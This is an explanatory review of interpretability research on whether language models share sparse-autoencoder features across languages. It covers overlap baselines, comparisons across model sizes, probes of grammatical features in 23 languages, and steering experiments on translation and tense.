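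SAE-LAPE calculates how often each feature is active in each language. It calculates an entropy from these rates, much as Harrasse and colleagues do, but uses cut-offs to select the final features. To be selected, a feature has to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the example texts in at least one language. The method then assigns the feature to every language where its rate is at least half of its highest rate. For example, a feature that is active on 30% of French tokens, 16% of Spanish tokens and very few tokens in other languages counts as shared by French and Spanish. If the Spanish rate were 14%, the feature would count as French-specific.

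Very few features can pass the first cut-off. These SAEs keep only 32 active features per token, so within any one language fewer than 320 features per layer, or 5,120 over 16 layers, can be active on more than a tenth of tokens. A feature for size or for antonyms, like those in the "small" example, would be active on far less than a tenth of the tokens in ordinary text. SAE-LAPE was designed to find features that are active almost constantly in a language, and 503 is the number of very frequent features with a similar rate in two or more languages. This count is weak evidence of what share of concepts the languages have in common. Among the 1,043 features that passed the filters, 48% were shared, but that figure also depends on the cut-offs.

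Among the selected features, those specific to one language and those shared by two to eight were mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers. The late layers therefore look language-specific, as in the paragraph test, but the early layers look more multilingual than they did there. Very frequent features near the input may respond to things like punctuation, which most languages have, whereas the paragraph test also counts the many rarer features that respond to particular words.

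Andrylie and colleagues also tested whether the features common to all 15 languages affect the model. They subtracted these features at every position and measured perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse. At the strongest setting, perplexity rose in every language, from about 10% in English to 26% in Bulgarian and Turkish. Adding the features also made predictions worse almost everywhere. The features therefore affect predictions in all 15 languages, though the test does not establish what they represent.

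### What moves the number

Even with the same model and texts, the number of shared features depends on what counts as an active feature. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses dictionaries with two common rules, JumpReLU and TopK. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets any strength below it to zero. TopK keeps the k strongest features and sets all others to zero, so a feature that is equally strong on the English and French texts can be missing from the French list just because other features were stronger on the French text.

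The Serbian results come from JumpReLU SAEs, so Karne checked whether features close to their activation thresholds could have driven them. At the middle layer mentioned above, the typical active feature's activation was 1.67 times its threshold, and only about 12% of active features were within 10% of their thresholds. Karne also repeated the experiment with less sparse SAEs, which activate more features per text. The lists were larger and noisier, but the comparisons kept the same order and the same pattern across layers.

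Neither rule accounts for the SAE's reconstruction error, which is on neither list and so can't change the overlap. An SAE that reconstructs the model's activations poorly on Serbian text could therefore distort the comparison, as could a CLT trained mostly on English text.

**Dictionary width.** When Karne replaced the 16,384-feature dictionaries with ones about 16 times as wide, the overlap fell in every comparison, but the order of the comparisons and their layer profiles stayed nearly the same. Karne attributes the drop to sparser activation in the wider dictionary. Features also tend to become more specific as a dictionary grows, which could contribute to the drop. For example, one shared "plural" feature might split into an English one and a Russian one. Rare features also tend to have low overlap by chance. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) accounts for this when comparing two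 dictionaries by checking each feature against random sets of activations of the same size.

A text has many tokens, so a researcher has to combine their features into one list. Karne tried using the final token, the average over tokens and the maximum over tokens. With the maximum, overlaps were close to 1 for everything. With the average, they varied erratically from layer to layer, but the order of the comparisons stayed the same. Only the final token clearly separated related sentences from unrelated ones.

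When a study counts features active anywhere in a text, the overlap between texts depends on their length. Suppose every feature had a 1% chance of being active on any token, whatever the text was about. Then 18% of features would have been active at least once after 20 tokens, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. By the formula given earlier, the expected overlap between two unrelated texts of these lengths would be about 0.10, 0.46 and 0.91. Real features differ widely in how common they are, and most are much rarer than this, so the effect should be smaller. But longer texts will still tend to raise the baseline and leave less room for translations to exceed it, so the unrelated texts need to be about as long as the translations.

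Sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. The sentences in Karne's experiment averaged 26 tokens in English and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic, because Gemma's tokenizer cuts Serbian words into more pieces. Differences in token count had little influence on the comparison of scripts, explaining only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the two forms of Serbian. But the experiment measured overlap at the final token, and a count over all tokens might be more affected.

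### Why 90% and 5% may not mean what they seem to

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* applied the same method to five small models and got very different results. The models solved school maths problems in six languages. The researchers trained an SAE at each of many layers, keeping 128 active features per token, and divided the number of features common to two languages by 128. Depending on the layer, this fraction was 87–96% in Gemma-3-4B and 4–6% in Llama-3.2-3B. In the two Qwen3 models, it rose with depth from 11–15% to 50–62%.

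In the raw counts, Gemma uses nearly the same features in every language and Llama uses almost entirely different ones. But the Gemma SAEs also shared about 90% of their features between different maths problems, so most of the overlap cannot come from the content of a particular problem. It may come from features that are active on nearly all text of this kind. The 90% figure is not evidence of shared concepts until a baseline is subtracted.

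The low figure for Llama is also hard to interpret. Each model wrote its own solution in each language, and the researchers matched tokens by their distance from the end, so the tokens they compared could belong to different steps of the reasoning. This problem affects every model, but Llama's dictionaries were also trained on less data, because Llama solved only 60 of the problems correctly in all six languages, compared with 137 for Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from a closely related series, Karne found that the features of sentences with the same meaning overlapped well above the baseline in the middle layers. It seems unlikely that such similar models would differ completely in whether they share features, so I would attribute more of the gap to the method than to Llama itself.

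The units also differ between studies. A shared fraction of 90% corresponds to an overlap of about 0.82, and Karne's overlap of 0.39 corresponds to a shared fraction of 56%. The units are easy to convert, but other differences remain. Karne's figure for a change of script was 0.73 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B. Both experiments used the same sentences and formula, but their SAEs had different widths and training methods, so the gap could come from the models, the SAEs or both.

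Comparisons within one model and one dictionary avoid most of these problems. Karne's four comparisons, for example, stayed in the same order when changes in width and sparsity altered the figures. Comparing a small model with a large one is harder, because each model needs its own dictionary, and a difference in overlap may reflect how well each dictionary fits its model.

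## Comparing smaller and larger models

The best-known evidence that larger models share more features between languages comes from a comparison of just two models. In its plain-language summary, Anthropic wrote that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and that shared circuitry increases with model size.

### What Anthropic disclosed

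The technical paper is less specific. On the paragraph test, the gain was most notable for the two language pairs without a common alphabet, English–Chinese and French–Chinese, but Lindsey and colleagues give no ratio. They also refer to the other model only as "the smaller model" and don't give its name, training data or number of parameters (the learned numbers that researchers usually count to measure a model's size). Readers therefore can't work out how much larger the model with more sharing was.

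It is also unclear from either account whether the doubling was measured before or after subtracting the baseline, or which layers and language pairs it covers. Suppose the smaller model's overlap were 0.20 and Haiku's 0.30, with a baseline of 0.10 in both. Haiku's overlap would be 1.5 times as high, but its overlap above the baseline would be twice as high. If Haiku's overlap were instead 0.40 and its baseline 0.25, its overlap would be twice as high, but its overlap above the baseline would be only 1.5 times as high. "Proportion of its features" could also mean the fraction of each text's features that are shared. When overlap doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, that fraction rises from 33% to 57%, which is less than double.

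Even with a precise definition, a comparison of two models can't establish a trend. Testing many paragraphs makes the measurement of each model more reliable, but establishing a trend requires more models. The two models may also differ in ways other than size. For example, if the smaller model was trained on much less Chinese text, language pairs that include Chinese would probably show the largest gain even if size had no effect.

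### Gemma 3 at three sizes

Karne repeated the Serbian experiment on Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B, using the same sentences as for the 27-billion-parameter model. The SAEs again came from Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's public collection for Gemma 3. In all three models, changing the script reduced the overlap less than changing the language did, and the overlap between English sentences and Russian paraphrases was well above the baseline. The baselines were nearly identical across sizes.

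A model with 1 billion parameters already has features that English and Russian share. It is harder to tell whether it has fewer of them than larger models do, because Karne shows the results for the smaller models as curves, without average overlaps, and concludes only that the pattern is robust to scale. The curves for the 1B model are also noisier.

A related experiment does give figures for each size. Karne took features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose automatically written labels described content, such as "airport" or "musical instruments". Karne then checked whether each feature was also active on the Serbian translation, and counted a miss if it was not. The table gives the miss rates, averaged over the two Serbian scripts, using labels from Google's Gemini for all three models.

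| Approximate depth in the model | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.8% | 23.2% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 35.6% | 20.4% | 21.8% |
| 65% | 36.8% | 26.0% | 22.3% |
| 85% | 53.8% | 32.6% | 26.3% |

At the deepest of these layers, the miss rate for Serbian falls from more than half in the smallest model to about a quarter in the largest. This improvement seems specific to Serbian, because the miss rates for reworded English sentences at that depth are 6%, 10% and 8% from the smallest model to the largest.

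Most of the drop in miss rate comes between 1B and 12B. The rate falls another 6 points at 27B, but that is not much larger than the effect of changing who writes the labels. With labels from Claude, the 27B model's miss rate is 30.1% instead of 26.3%. At 25% depth, the smallest model has the lowest miss rate, though with a wide margin of error (8% to 27%).

I think this is the best public evidence that sharing extends further in larger models, but it addresses a narrower question than Anthropic's comparison does. Because it starts with features that English and Russian already share, it does not show how many such features each model has, and a small model with very few could still score well.

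The experiment also partly tests Anthropic's finding about alphabets. The miss rate at the deepest layer fell about equally for both Serbian scripts between the 1B and 27B models, by 27 points for Latin and 28 points for Cyrillic. However, the experiment used only features that had already passed a test in both English and Russian, so it may have excluded the features for which a change of alphabet matters most.

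### Two comparisons within Qwen3

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, compares Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B using toxic and harmless texts in 13 languages. For each language and layer, the team picked the ten SAE features that were active on toxic texts much more often than on harmless ones, then measured how much the languages' lists overlapped. In both models the overlap was highest in the middle layers. It was somewhat stronger and more stable in the larger model.

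They then used the features they had found in English to detect toxic texts in the other languages. This worked better and more consistently in the 8B model. In English, the best detectors in both models scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed toxic texts and false alarms, so the larger model's advantage in other languages probably doesn't come from having much better English features.

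This result agrees with Anthropic's, but it concerns one topic and very short lists of features. If two languages have ten features each and share five, the overlap is 0.33, and a sixth shared feature raises it to 0.43. The team describes the difference between the models only in words and charts, so the exact size of the difference is unclear.

Size made little difference to the amount of sharing in another comparison within Qwen3, from Bogdanov and Huang's study of maths solutions in six languages, *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. Averaged over the layers they measured, two languages shared 27% of their active features in Qwen3-1.7B and 28% in Qwen3-4B. Which model shared more depended on the layer. About three quarters of the way through, the larger model shared more (24% against 18%), but at the last layer measured,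 the smaller one did (62% against 51%).

These percentages include the baseline. Many of the most consistently shared features respond to punctuation at the end of a sentence or to phrases that introduce the answer, so they are weak evidence of shared mathematical concepts. The range of sizes is also narrow, because the larger model has only about 2.4 times as many parameters as the smaller one.

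Bogdanov and Huang also tested whether the shared features are interchangeable. They took the features active in both languages, replaced their strengths in one language with their strengths in the other, and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. Their score is:

disruption per feature = (change after a swap between languages − change after a swap within one language) ÷ number of features swapped

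A low score means a feature's value in one language can replace its value in another. About 60% of the way through the model, the score was 0.042 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.007 in Qwen3-4B. Three quarters of the way through, the scores were 0.027 and 0.013, and at the last layer measured they were close. So the larger model may use its shared features more interchangeably in some layers, even though it doesn't have a larger proportion of them. A simpler measure, how often swapping these values changed the model's most likely next token, gives less support for this, because the rates were similar in both models from about three quarters of the way on.

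Bogdanov and Huang conclude that architecture matters more than scale, because models of similar size from different families gave very different results. Gemma and Llama differed widely, as described above, and languages shared only 1–17% of active features in Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. But the study doesn't show that architecture is the cause, because these families also differ in training data and tokenizer, and some of the variation comes from the measurement problems described earlier.

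### Comparisons without a dictionary

Gidi and colleagues repeated their comparison of attention heads for verb agreement at different model sizes, using 16 languages and three model families: BLOOM (560 million to 7.1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion), and Qwen2 (0.5 to 7 billion). In some families, the languages' maps of important heads became more similar as size increased, while in others the similarity levelled off or changed only slightly.

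The analysis included only prompts on which the model produced the correct verb form, so a small model is less likely to look different merely because it fails at the task. Accuracy in a language did not reliably predict how similar the attention heads important for that language were to those important for other languages. The number of shared features could still rise with model size even if the same heads remained important.

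The table puts these results together, along with the older finding for XLM-R.

| Study | Models compared | What the study measured | Languages | Sharing in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku and an unnamed smaller model | CLT features active on translated paragraphs | 3 | Higher |
| Karne, overlap | Gemma 3: 1B, 12B, 27B | SAE features active at the final token | 3 | Same pattern, no averages by size |
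| Karne, misses | Gemma 3: 1B, 12B, 27B | English–Russian features that extend to Serbian | 3 | Higher in deeper layers, mainly from 1B to 12B |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B | Ten toxicity features per language and layer | 13 | Somewhat higher |
| Bogdanov and Huang | Qwen3: 1.7B, 4B | SAE features active on maths solutions | 6 | About the same on average |
| Gidi and colleagues | BLOOM, Gemma 2 and Qwen2, 0.5B to 9B | Attention heads important for agreement | 16 | Mixed |
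| Stańczak and colleagues | XLM-R: base, large | Neurons informative about grammar | 43 | Generally lower |

The studies differ too much to settle the question by counting rows. The XLM-R result, for example, concerns neurons in an older kind of model, so it doesn't directly test Anthropic's claim about features. *Language Defaults Before Content*, a more recent study that also uses Gemma Scope 2, found the same order of processing stages in three models, though at different layers. This suggests the order isn't peculiar to one model. But the models, with 4, 8 and 9 billion parameters, come from three different families, so the study can't isolate the effect of size. None of these studies includes a current frontier model.

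### Other things that change with size

Karne used a dictionary of 16,384 features for every size of Gemma 3, so the smallest model has the most features per activation dimension. This may lower its overlap and make sharing seem to rise with model size. Qwen-Scope instead uses 16 features per dimension, or about 32,000 for Qwen3-1.7B and 64,000 for Qwen3-8B. If the absolute number of features matters more than the ratio, this choice would tend to lower the larger model's overlap. The increase in Qwen-Scope is slightly more convincing for that reason.

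The way a dictionary is trained can affect the shared fraction even more than its width does. Bogdanov and Huang trained a second SAE for each layer, called a geometry-invariant SAE. It learns both to reconstruct the activations and to give similar features to solutions of the same problem, whatever their language. At layer 23 of Qwen3-4B, the shared fraction was 17% with the ordinary SAE and 41% with the new one. The second SAE was designed to find sharing, so researchers wouldn't produce a difference this large by accident, but the result shows that the shared fraction depends on the SAE as well as the model.

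A higher shared fraction doesn't always mean that features are more interchangeable. The new SAE reduced the disruption from swapping features between languages at every layer measured in both Qwen models, but at none of the 16 layers in Gemma-3-4B and only 7 of 17 in Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 17 of the Llama model, the shared fraction rose from 6% to 9%, while the disruption per feature more than tripled. Even if a larger model shares more features, researchers still need to test whether its features can replace one another across languages.

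Developers may train a larger model for longer, on more text or on a different mixture of languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that each learned from only one language. It measures how similarly two models arrange matching sentences. This similarity rose steadily as the training text increased from 5 MB to 1,000 MB, while the baseline for mismatched sentences stayed near zero. More data can therefore make representations in different languages more alike, even when no model was trained on both languages.

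Newer training can have a similar effect in models of roughly the same size. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) compares Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and finds that the ratio of shared to language-exclusive neurons rose with each generation. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) describes a shift from language-specific to shared neurons within a single training run, and finds that, for a typical concept, about a sixth of the 500 most selective neurons are common to any two languages. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had more training than the smaller model, or later and better training, that alone could have raised its overlap.

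*Alignment without Transfer* (2026) varies the tokenizer while keeping its vocabulary at 64,000 tokens. The tokenizers were trained on text in 2, 5, 20 or 419 languages. With fewer languages, the models' representations of translations were more closely aligned in the early and middle layers. For English and German, a standard alignment score first reached 0.90 at layer 10 with the 2-language tokenizer and at layer 13 with the 419-language one. In the main comparison, between the 5-language and 419-language tokenizers, alignment in the later layers was high with both. Models from one family usually have the same tokenizer, so differences in tokenizers are a bigger concern for comparisons between families and for Anthropic's unnamed model.

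**Depth.** Larger models usually have more layers, which affects any average over layers. Suppose the overlap between languages in every model is 0.1 in the first five and last five layers and 0.5 in the layers between. A 20-layer model would then average 0.30 and a 60-layer model 0.43, although their middle layers have the same overlap. Comparing layers at the same relative depth doesn't fully solve this, because a quarter of the way through is layer 5 in the smaller model, where the overlap is 0.1, and layer 15 in the larger one, where it is 0.5.

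**Competence in the weaker language.** A model that barely understands Serbian can't represent a Serbian sentence in the same way as its English translation. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) reports maths results in many languages for the same Gemma 3 sizes as Karne's experiment. Average accuracy in the target languages was 26% for the 1B model, 88% for 12B and 93% for 27B. The transfer gap, which measures how much ability a model loses in those languages, fell from 24.7 points to 7.9 and then 4.1. As with the Serbian misses, most of the improvement came between 1B and 12B.

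That similarity makes competence a plausible explanation for Karne's result, although maths accuracy is an indirect measure of how well a model understands Serbian news or travel writing. A small gap can also result from low accuracy. The smallest Gemma 4 model in the same study has a gap of 5 points, but it answers only 13% of the problems correctly, so its accuracy has little room to fall.

Competence is difficult to control for because it might result from shared features. If a larger model performs better in Serbian because it reuses its English and Russian features, comparing only equally competent models would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

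### A study that could separate these explanations

Researchers could test this better by training models of at least four sizes on the same multilingual text, in the same order and with the same tokenizer. Training each size several times from different random starts would show how much sharing varies when size stays constant. If two 1B models differ as much as a 1B and an 8B model do, the difference between the 1B and 8B models can't be attributed to size. Researchers could also add layers in one series of models and widen the layers in another, to separate the effect of depth from that of the total number of parameters.

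Researchers would save copies of each model throughout training and compare the models twice, once after they have seen the same amount of text and once when they predict text in the weaker language equally well. For example, if an 8B model reached a certain accuracy in Serbian after 100 billion tokens and a 1B model reached it after 400 billion, the second comparison would use those two copies. If the larger model shares more features in both comparisons, better Serbian can't fully explain the difference. If it shares more only when the amount of text is equal, the extra sharing is correlated with competence, and intervention experiments would be needed to test whether sharing causes the competence.

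Each model would also need several dictionaries, trained on text with equal amounts of each language. Some should have the same number of features in every model, and others the same number relative to the model's activations. The researchers should check that the dictionaries reconstruct each language about equally well across model sizes. They could then measure translations against paraphrases, in a score such as:

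sharing = (overlap of translations − overlap of unrelated texts in the same two languages) ÷ (overlap of paraphrases in one language − overlap of unrelated texts in that language)

A score of 0 would mean that translations share no more features than unrelated texts do, and 1 would mean that translating a text reduces overlap no more than rewording it does. If the overlap were 0.40 for translations, with a baseline of 0.10, and 0.65 for paraphrases, with a baseline of 0.15, the score would be 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Overly specific features would lower the overlap of both translations and paraphrases, so this score should depend less on the feature dictionary than the raw overlap does. Swapping features and comparing attention heads would be checks that depend less on counting features.

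Training so many models is expensive, but researchers could run a partial version of the test on existing ones. Qwen-Scope includes SAEs for every layer of Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, all with the same ratio of features to activations. Researchers could run the Serbian sentences through these three models and publish the overlap and baseline for every layer. The SAEs for the 27B model come from an instruction-tuned version, whereas the other two sets come from base models. Gidi and colleagues found that instruction tuning caused no consistent change in how similar the important heads were across languages, so this mismatch may not matter much, but researchers would need to check whether the same is true of features. The test would still not separate the effect of size from the effects of competence and depth.

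## Features for number, gender and tense across 23 languages

The size comparisons measure how many features two languages share, but they reveal little about what most of those features represent. Grammar is useful for studying this because linguists have labelled sentences in many languages with the same categories. A researcher can look up which nouns are plural in Turkish and Portuguese sentences, then check whether the same feature responds to them in both languages. Brinkmann and colleagues did this for case, gender, number, person, tense and negation in 23 languages.

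The study used two models with 8 billion parameters each, so it doesn't test the effect of size. More than 90% of the training text for Meta's Llama-3-8B is English, whereas Cohere developed Aya-23-8B specifically for the 23 languages, which include Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Turkish and Vietnamese. If a model needs balanced training data to form shared grammatical features, Aya should have more of them than Llama.

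### Training the probes and the dictionary

The sentences come from Universal Dependencies, a multilingual collection in which every word has labels for its part of speech and grammatical form. Brinkmann and colleagues kept 14 labels that occur in at least six of the languages, such as "plural", "feminine", "past" and "dative".

For each label and language, they ran the sentences through the model and summed the activations of all the tokens in each sentence at the end of layer 16, halfway through the model. They then trained a logistic regression probe to predict from this sum whether the label occurs in the sentence. The probe multiplies each entry of the sum by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. A high score means that the sentence probably contains, say, a plural.

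Adding up the tokens removes information about which word has the label. For example, "The teacher helped the students" contains both a singular and a plural noun, but the probe receives only the total. It may therefore rely partly on things that often accompany plurals, such as the commas in a list.

The researchers also trained an SAE on each model's activations at the same layer, with eight features for every entry in the activation, or about 33,000 in all. They used 250 million tokens from The Pile, a collection of mostly English text. To check that the Llama SAE also works in other languages, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured the effect on the model's prediction error, or loss:

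loss recovered = (loss with reconstructions − loss with activations set to zero) ÷ (original loss − loss with activations set to zero)

A score of 1 means the replacement does no harm, and 0 means it is as bad as erasing the layer. The SAE scored 0.93 in English and French, 0.90 in German, 0.85 in Turkish and 0.81 in Chinese. It works reasonably well in languages that were rare in its training text, but it misses more in some of them. These misses could make sharing look more common than it is, as with CLTs trained on English web pages.

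### Attribution patching

The next step was to find which SAE features each probe depends on. The direct method is activation patching, applied to one feature at a time. For example, a researcher could run the model on "The dog" and "The dogs", copy a feature's strength from one run into the other, and record how much a score changes, such as the probability of "barks" relative to "bark". The drawback is that each of the 33,000 features needs its own run.

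Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together:

estimated effect = slope × (strength on the contrasting sentence − strength on the original sentence)

The slope, or gradient, is the rate at which the score rises as the feature gets stronger. The model runs forward once on each sentence, and one backward pass then calculates every feature's slope. Suppose a feature has a strength of 4 on a plural sentence and 0 on the singular version, and its slope for the "plural" score is 0.5. Giving the feature its singular value should then change the score by an estimated 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2.

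This first-order estimate treats the slope as constant. If the slope were 0.5 at a strength of 4 but rose steadily to 1.5 as the strength fell to 0, the average slope would be 1 and the true effect would be −4. Brinkmann and colleagues used a slower version of the method, based on integrated gradients, that measures the slope at ten points between the two values.

For these probes, even the simple formula should be exact. The SAE and the probe read the same layer, so nothing non-linear comes between a feature and the probe's score. If w is the probe's list of weights and v is the feature's direction, then:

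feature's contribution to the score = (w · v) × (sum of the feature's strengths over the tokens)

The slope is always w · v. A feature therefore ranks highly if its direction matches the probe's weights and its strength differs enough between sentences, regardless of how the second half of the model uses it. The researchers call these features causally relevant in the sense that they affect the probe. They later used translation to test separately whether the features affect the model's words.

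### How much the languages share

The overlap of up to 50% mentioned earlier comes from comparing the 32 features this method ranked highest in each language. Overlap was higher for concepts that more languages mark, such as number. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

In Llama-3-8B, feature 31536 responds to plural nouns in English, German, Finnish and Indonesian. The Indonesian example forms its plural by repeating the noun ("lelaki-lelaki", meaning "men"), so the feature can't just be responding to an ending like the English *-s*. Another feature, 10710, responds to the past tense in English, German, Dutch and Finnish. Both features respond to Finnish although it isn't among the study's 23 languages.

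The number of languages in which a feature is influential roughly follows a power law. Many features matter in only one or a few languages, and a small number matter in nearly all of them.

Overlap was similar in Llama and Aya for most labels, with negation among the few exceptions. Brinkmann and colleagues take this as evidence that the amount of training text may matter more than the balance between languages. That is plausible, since even a tenth of a very large collection is a lot of text. But the two models differ in other ways, and tracing how such features form would require models trained on controlled mixtures of languages. The SAEs may also have missed a difference between the models, because both SAEs were trained on the same mostly English collection and were unlikely to pick up features that Aya uses only in Korean or Hindi.

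The average overlap between different labels, the stricter baseline described earlier, was 13.9%, so it is unlikely that the same features turn up for every label. The overlap varied widely between pairs of labels (±10.7 points). It was 40.6% for masculine and singular, which words such as the French "il" and the Hebrew הוא help to explain because they are both. The 13.9% is an average, while the 50% overlap within a label is a maximum, so the typical gap between overlap within a label and overlap across labels is smaller than the difference between those two numbers.

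### Removing the shared features

The study counts a feature as multilingual if it is in the top 32 for the same label in at least two languages. In Llama-3-8B, removing all of these features reduced the probes' accuracy to 61% on average. The researchers then ranked the features by the number of languages in which each one was influential and by its average effect. Removing only the top quarter still reduced accuracy to 64%.

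The two-language threshold is low, because a feature shared only by French and Spanish would meet it. The result for the top quarter is more informative, since it suggests that the most widely shared features affect the probes most. But the ranking exaggerates this because it also takes into account the size of each feature's effect. The top quarter would therefore tend to contain the strongest features, and removing those would affect the probes most even if they were no more widely shared than the rest. The researchers also removed features that were influential in only one language, and concluded that the probes rely mainly on the widely shared ones. A stricter comparison would match the two groups of features in number and strength.

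The researchers describe the probes' accuracy after removal as near chance, but chance depends on how common each label is. If half the sentences contain a plural, guessing gives 50%, and a probe at 61% still has some information. The probes were also trained before the features were removed, so new probes trained on what is left might recover more of the grammar. Averaging over languages can also hide large differences between them. A survey of the field, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), recommends that studies of this kind report results for each language and test whether a feature has the same effect in different languages.

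In a web summary of *Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2025), the researchers write that removing the features reduces the model's own ability to predict grammatical properties, such as subject-verb agreement, to near chance. But the paper's experiment measured only the probes, which can read information that the model never uses. The model might also keep a second copy of the information elsewhere.

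There is evidence that models do not always use the features that detect a grammatical property when they write. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no comparable effect on the model's text. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found that in Pythia-70M, a very small model, more features were active on English plural nouns than had any effect on the verb when altered. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* similarly reports that removing one French feature from Gemma 3 suppressed its production of French but left its comprehension intact.

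### Steering a translation

To test whether shared features affect what a model writes, Brinkmann and colleagues steered single features while Llama-3-8B translated short sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. They tested number, gender and tense, but left out gender for Turkish, which doesn't mark it. The sentences came in pairs that differed in one property, such as "When Mary is in the bed, she" and "When Mary was in the bed, she". Each prompt began with two example translations.

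For each concept, the researchers picked the multilingual feature whose activity was easiest to interpret. They found its highest strength in 20 million tokens of multilingual web text, then set the feature to a multiple of that value during translation. They tried several multiples and kept the best one. They made the change only at the last token of each generation step, and they kept the SAE's error term so that the parts of the activation the SAE can't reproduce didn't change.

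They then gave the model the steered and unsteered translations as new text, without any steering, and applied the probes to both. A steering attempt succeeded if the probe for the chosen concept labeled the two translations differently. The researchers conclude that changing one feature is often enough to flip the concept, but often fails for some concepts. With 64 examples per setting, a success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so modest differences between languages could be due to chance.

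The translation test uses the same probes that helped to select the features, but applies them to the finished text in a separate run. A feature can therefore change the probes' output only by changing the words. This makes the result less circular and more convincing than the ablation result, where the features could affect the probes directly.

A second score, selectivity, is the proportion of translation pairs in which none of the other probes changed its label. The researchers found that interference with other concepts was generally rare. An edit that had no effect would be perfectly selective, so this score needs to be read alongside the success rate. When an edit successfully changed its target concept, high selectivity makes it less likely that the edit just scrambled the text.

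Steering unrelated features with equal strength would be a more direct check for disruption. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a related control for number and pronoun gender. It keeps the sentences the same but replaces the target tokens with arbitrary ones, on the grounds that a well-calibrated intervention should not generalise to them.

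The researchers also steered translations of more natural sentences from Flores-101, a collection of professional translations. In one example, the Turkish source describes television news showing white smoke. Turning up the past-tense feature changed "is showing" to "showed" in the English translation. It also changed "the chimney of the plant" to "the reactor", which the tense probe would not detect.

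A feminine feature had a broader effect on the German translation of an English sentence about a man meeting Singapore's deputy prime minister, Wong Kan Seng. Steering changed "er" (he) to "sie" (she) and also gave the minister a feminine title, so the feature doesn't act on just one person in the sentence. In a French-to-Spanish example about dinosaurs with wings, a singular feature changed the object pronoun, a noun and two verbs so that they agreed, but left the subject "pocos" ("few people") plural. The coordinated changes suggest that the feature influences a grammatical choice that several later words depend on, since raising the probability of one word would not produce them.

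These examples are selected successes. In other cases steering failed or produced degenerate text, and the best strength differed between concepts and between languages. The researchers typically had to push features beyond any value they take on ordinary text, and at extreme values a model may repeat one token indefinitely. They acknowledge that simpler methods can steer models more precisely. One is difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on, say, singular examples from the average on plural ones and uses the result as the steering direction. Like the antonym edits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, these experiments show that a shared feature can control the output, but they provide little evidence of how much it normally contributes.

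### A separate test with tense

In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) studied past, present and future tense in eight languages, including Hindi and Thai, using Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama model above. They first located the layers that matter for choosing a verb's tense. To do this, they added noise to the representations of the input tokens, which made the right verb form less likely, and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. In the languages they evaluated, restoring the output of the attention heads around layer 16 helped the most. This result, which is based on the model's own predictions instead of a probe, supports the earlier study's choice of layer 16, at least for tense.

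Tumurchuluun and colleagues next looked for English tense features in two sets of SAEs. The first was Llama Scope, a public collection trained mainly on English text. Substituting its reconstructions at layers 15 and 16 reduced the model's accuracy on English past-tense questions from 81% to 13%, well below the 33% expected from guessing. The reconstructions were too inaccurate, which shows why it matters that Brinkmann and colleagues kept the error term. The lack of other languages in the training text can't explain the drop, because the questions were in English. Tumurchuluun and colleagues then trained their own SAEs on Wikipedia text in seven languages, not including German, and substituting those reconstructions hardly changed the accuracy.

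Each question was a sentence with a missing verb, such as "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman", and the model had to choose between "barks", "barked" and "will bark". There were 500 questions for each tense. The researchers multiplied the strength of the English features for the correct tense and tested whether accuracy improved in English and German. If the features work in both directions, strengthening them should raise accuracy and weakening them should lower it or leave it the same.

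| Questions | No steering | Layer 15, features × 5 | Layer 15, features × 0.1 | Layer 16, features × 2 | Layer 16, features × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English past | 81% | 84% | 80% | 80% | 81% |
| English present | 39% | 36% | 39% | 42% | 38% |
| English future | 76% | 85% | 74% | 78% | 77% |
| German past | 63% | 68% | 63% | 65% | 67% |
| German present | 60% | 66% | 64% | 71% | 72% |
| German future | 44% | 44% | 42% | 38% | 36% |

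Tumurchuluun and colleagues conclude that English features transfer to the German past and present tenses but not to the future. They suggest word order may be the reason. A German main clause puts "wird" ("will") in second position and the main verb at the end, so the words that mark the future tense appear in different places than in English. They leave open whether tokenization or word frequency also contributes.

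The layer 15 results fit their conclusion for the past tense, where strengthening the features raised accuracy by 5 points and weakening them left it unchanged. The layer 16 results do not fit it, because weakening the features had nearly the same effect on German as strengthening them in all three tenses. Strengthening them produced the largest German gain, from 60% to 71% in the present tense, but weakening them gave 72%, so the gain can't be due to the features pushing the model towards their own tense. Perhaps any disturbance at that layer makes the model favour the present tense in German. The evidence for transfer is therefore weaker than the best scores suggest, and rests mostly on one tense at one layer.

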